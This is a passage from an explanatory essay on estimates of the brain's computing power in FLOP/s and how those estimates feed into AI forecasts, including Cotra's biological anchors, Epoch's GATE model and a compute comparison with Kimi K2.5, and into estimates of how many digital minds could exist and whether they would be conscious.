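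He also saw promise in considering what a programmer of unlimited skill could make a machine do, rather than what it is doing now, and then finding the fewest FLOP/s needed for the most demanding of those tasks. Such a programmer would not run slow Fourier transforms on a V100 and could not get more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of it, so the method gives the right answer for the V100. It also matches what people usually want to know about a computer's capacity, which is whether it is powerful enough for a given job.

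For a brain, it is hard to decide what counts as programming. If only speech, reading and other ordinary teaching count, the answer depends on how well people can learn. If direct changes to synapses count, a rule is needed to exclude changes drastic enough to turn the brain into a different device. Carlsmith thought such a rule might be possible but did not try to write one.

If someone did, a brain could have a single capacity in FLOP/s even if it had many equally good models. But the published estimates don't measure this capacity. The capacity could also be much higher than the FLOP/s needed for anything people normally do, because a perfectly programmed brain might do far harder things.

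### Carlsmith's probabilities for one kind of model

Carlsmith gave detailed probabilities for only one version of these concepts. He imagined a program that can do the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Each unit and connection must play roughly the same role in the task as its counterpart in the brain. Without this requirement, a program could include the brain's wiring but do the tasks entirely with some other, more efficient part.

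| Fewest FLOP/s for this kind of model | Probability | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% | Neurons fire less than he assumed, or one FLOP can cover several spikes |
| 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 30% | Simple neuron models are enough, and learning and dendrites add little |
| 10¹⁵–10¹⁷ | 30% | Learning, dendrites and other complications add up to about 100 times more |
| 10¹⁷–10²¹ | 20% | Synapses need an update at every time step, or each neuron needs a large network |
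| Above 10²¹ | 5% | The arguments from the brain's energy use are wrong, or its processes are very hard to copy with FLOPs |

On these figures, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has only a 45% chance of being enough, whereas Carlsmith thought it more likely than not to be enough for the tasks themselves. The two judgements are consistent because a program that is free to summarise groups of neurons, or to ignore them, may need less computation than one that must represent them all.

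Carlsmith admits that his condition is arbitrary and vague. Some of the 5% in the last row comes from his uncertainty about what the condition means. Better recordings of neurons would not remove that uncertainty.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a brain estimate in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that she treated the brain as proof that the computation that "trained" it is enough to produce a general intelligence. But there is no obvious way to say how much computation that was, so she used six hypotheses, called biological anchors:

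- The evolution anchor counts the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.
- The lifetime anchor counts the computation that one brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- Three neural network anchors start with an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long the network has to act before it finds out how well it did.
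- The genome anchor is similar, but bases the number of adjustable parameters on the amount of information in the human genome.

Under the lifetime anchor, the training compute is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by about 10⁹, the number of seconds in 32 years. For comparison, Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. That was among the largest published estimates at the time, and newer models may have used more.

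| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Computation in a lifetime (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4's training | Years earlier or later than for 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 | 2.9 earlier |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | – |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | 2.9 later |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times | 8.6 later |

The last column assumes that the computation used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, roughly as it has in recent years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years (log 10 / log 5). Moving from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a factor of 10,000, delays the date by less than six years. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same factor would delay it by about 27 years. An error in the brain estimate therefore shifts the date much more when computing power is growing slowly.

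Developers have already used more than the lifetime budget for every brain estimate in the table except the highest. This doesn't show that those estimates are too low, because a child's brain may learn more from each operation than today's training methods do, and it starts with whatever evolution has built into it.

The French AI safety organisation CeSIA reports that Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times the plain product for a brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Lower figures seemed too optimistic to her because things that people build are often less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

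The increase arises because Cotra needed to estimate how much computation people would use to find a system that could do the brain's tasks, whereas a brain estimate may indicate how much is enough to do them. Her allowance for this difference was as large as Carlsmith's entire range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She would have had to rely on judgement for that allowance even with a perfect measurement of the brain.

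The neural network anchors, which had most of the weight, can be more sensitive to the brain estimate. Suppose the estimate rises a hundredfold, and the artificial network therefore needs 100 times as many parameters. If it also needs 100 times as many training examples, total computation rises 10,000-fold, because each example takes 100 times as much computation. At fivefold yearly growth, this delays the date by nearly six years instead of three.

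Cotra's forecast also depended on how quickly algorithms would improve. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary training computation every 3.5 years, up to a total reduction of about a hundredfold. Faster progress would make the forecast date earlier for any given estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

In 2022, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her with anticipating the current AI boom and finds that most of her disputed assumptions have held up. But it concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

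### Forecasts based on what AI systems can do

Some newer forecasts use measurements of AI systems instead of estimates of the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its original model estimated the computation required from the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. Because these measurements come from systems that people have already built, the forecasters don't have to convert a brain estimate into a training budget. But they still have to assume that the trend in time horizons will continue, and that success on METR's tasks is a good guide to success at work.

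*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) takes an approach closer to Cotra's. It is an economic model with three connected parts. The first calculates how much computing power an investment buys, counting improvements in algorithms as extra hardware. The second calculates what share of work tasks AI can do, given the computation available for training and running it. The third calculates the effect on the economy, which determines how much more money goes into AI. Epoch AI says the work of Moravec and Cotra inspired the second part.

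GATE lets users choose how much computation full automation would require. The right value depends on what systems people could train, and the brain is only one source of evidence about that. In an optional version, investors are uncertain about the requirement and revise their beliefs as they see how many tasks AI has automated. A brain estimate could supply their first guess, but they would gradually replace it with what they learned from actual systems.

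With fivefold yearly growth in computation, a tenfold error in the amount needed to train a system moves the forecast date by 1.4 years. But a tenfold error in the FLOP/s needed to run one digital worker makes the forecast number of workers wrong by a factor of ten at every date.

### What a current AI system shows

If an AI system performs a human task, the computation it uses is an upper limit on the computation that the task requires. This limit holds whatever algorithm the brain uses, even if the system doesn't resemble a brain.

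Kimi K2.5 is a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, with weights that anyone can download. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each of these active parameters takes about one multiplication and one addition. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than most people read, one stream of output takes:

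32 billion × 2 FLOPs × 50 tokens per second = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This figure is about a third of the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. It leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which increases with the text's length. A system that makes 100 attempts at a problem in parallel would need 100 times as much, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's examples of human tasks include solving a software problem within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. A model like Kimi can write and correct software, solve many mathematical problems, and comment on a paper, though not always as well as an expert. But a model producing one stream of text is not controlling a body through continuous sight, hearing and touch. Its parameters also stay fixed while it works,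 so although it can use notes or earlier text, it cannot improve at a craft through months of practice as an apprentice does.

Carlsmith's figure has to be enough for whichever human task needs the most computation. Kimi's success at programming therefore doesn't show that 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for surgery or a years-long research project. It does show that some tasks people find difficult need no more computation than the lowest estimates for a whole brain.

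Kimi's training illustrates the difference between the computation needed to run a system and the computation needed to find it. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, the model behind Kimi, on 15.5 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOPs per active parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One stream would have to run for about 30,000 years to use that much computation, whereas the lifetime anchor allows for 32 years. Multiplying the finished model's computation per second by a human learning time would therefore underestimate its training computation by a factor of about 1,000.

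### Counting brains and counting minds

A brain estimate affects the result more when someone divides by it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how much machine computation different amounts of energy could support, in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres had between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s available for AI-type work in 2024. The next table divides this range by other estimates of the brain's computing power.

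| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Brain-equivalents in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 180 million to 1.1 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.8 million to 11 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Sharma's figure) | 180,000 to 1.1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 18,000 to 110,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2 to 11 |

Sharma uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and accepts that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". Whether the brain is more efficient than AI hardware depends on the figure chosen as well as on the brain's measured energy use. Sharma assumes that AI hardware performs 10¹² FLOPs per joule. A 20-watt brain with 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would perform 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per joule, making it 500 times as efficient as the hardware. With 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would perform 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per joule and be half as efficient.

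Sharma presents the brain-equivalent as a rough yardstick, not as a claim that a computer with that many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind. But in describing a civilisation with far more energy than ours, the paper converts 10¹⁰ brain-equivalents into about one "digital mind" per person. Dividing computing power by a processing rate can't justify that conversion, because it only gives the number of brain-equivalents available, and each could run a person-like program or a video service.

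*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) avoids part of this problem by defining a digital mind through traits that people can observe: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system need not have all five. Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scores each trait from 1 to 3 and squares the total to get the system's "degree of mindedness". A system with a total of 10 therefore counts as about twice as minded as one with a total of 7 (100 versus 49).

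Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. One is to predict how many people will adopt them for possible uses, such as virtual friends and office workers. The other is to project how much computing power will exist, assume that some share of it goes to digital minds, and convert that share into a number of individuals. Together, the estimates suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects demand to limit their number more than computing power does.

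For the conversion, Shiller needs the FLOP/s of AI systems that people will build and that have enough of the traits. A brain estimate would be a substitute for that figure, possibly a poor one. A virtual friend running on a model like Kimi might need about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s while talking and almost none while waiting for a reply. The number of individuals also depends on how we count them. One model on one group of processors could hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and Shiller would count a hundred individuals because that is the number from the users' side.

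Shiller does not claim that such systems would be conscious or have welfare, meaning that their lives could go well or badly for them. Estimates of the total welfare of digital minds may need to consider how closely those minds resemble a brain as well as how they perform. Carlsmith's definition of a task covers only inputs and outputs, so a program that simulates a particular person's neurons and one that looks up the same replies in an enormous table would perform equally well in every conversation. Many people would think that only the simulation could suffer.

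How much resemblance is necessary depends on what makes a being conscious. If a certain pattern of causes and effects does, as Chalmers has argued, a program must reproduce that pattern in enough detail, and the level of detail determines how many FLOP/s it needs. If something about living cells does, no number of FLOP/s is enough. Some philosophers also think a being could have welfare because it has desires, even without conscious experience. In that case, a system's performance might be much better evidence that it has welfare.

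In an estimate of how many conscious minds a computer could run, the required degree of resemblance to a brain need not be arbitrary. A correct theory of consciousness would determine which features of a brain matter. Philosophers and scientists have not agreed on such a theory, and an estimate based on task performance can't substitute for one. A data centre with 10²⁰ FLOP/s could run ten million programs that use 10¹³ FLOP/s each, or a thousand that use 10¹⁷. If only the more detailed programs would be conscious, the data centre could run at most a thousand conscious minds, even if each simpler program could do everything a person can.
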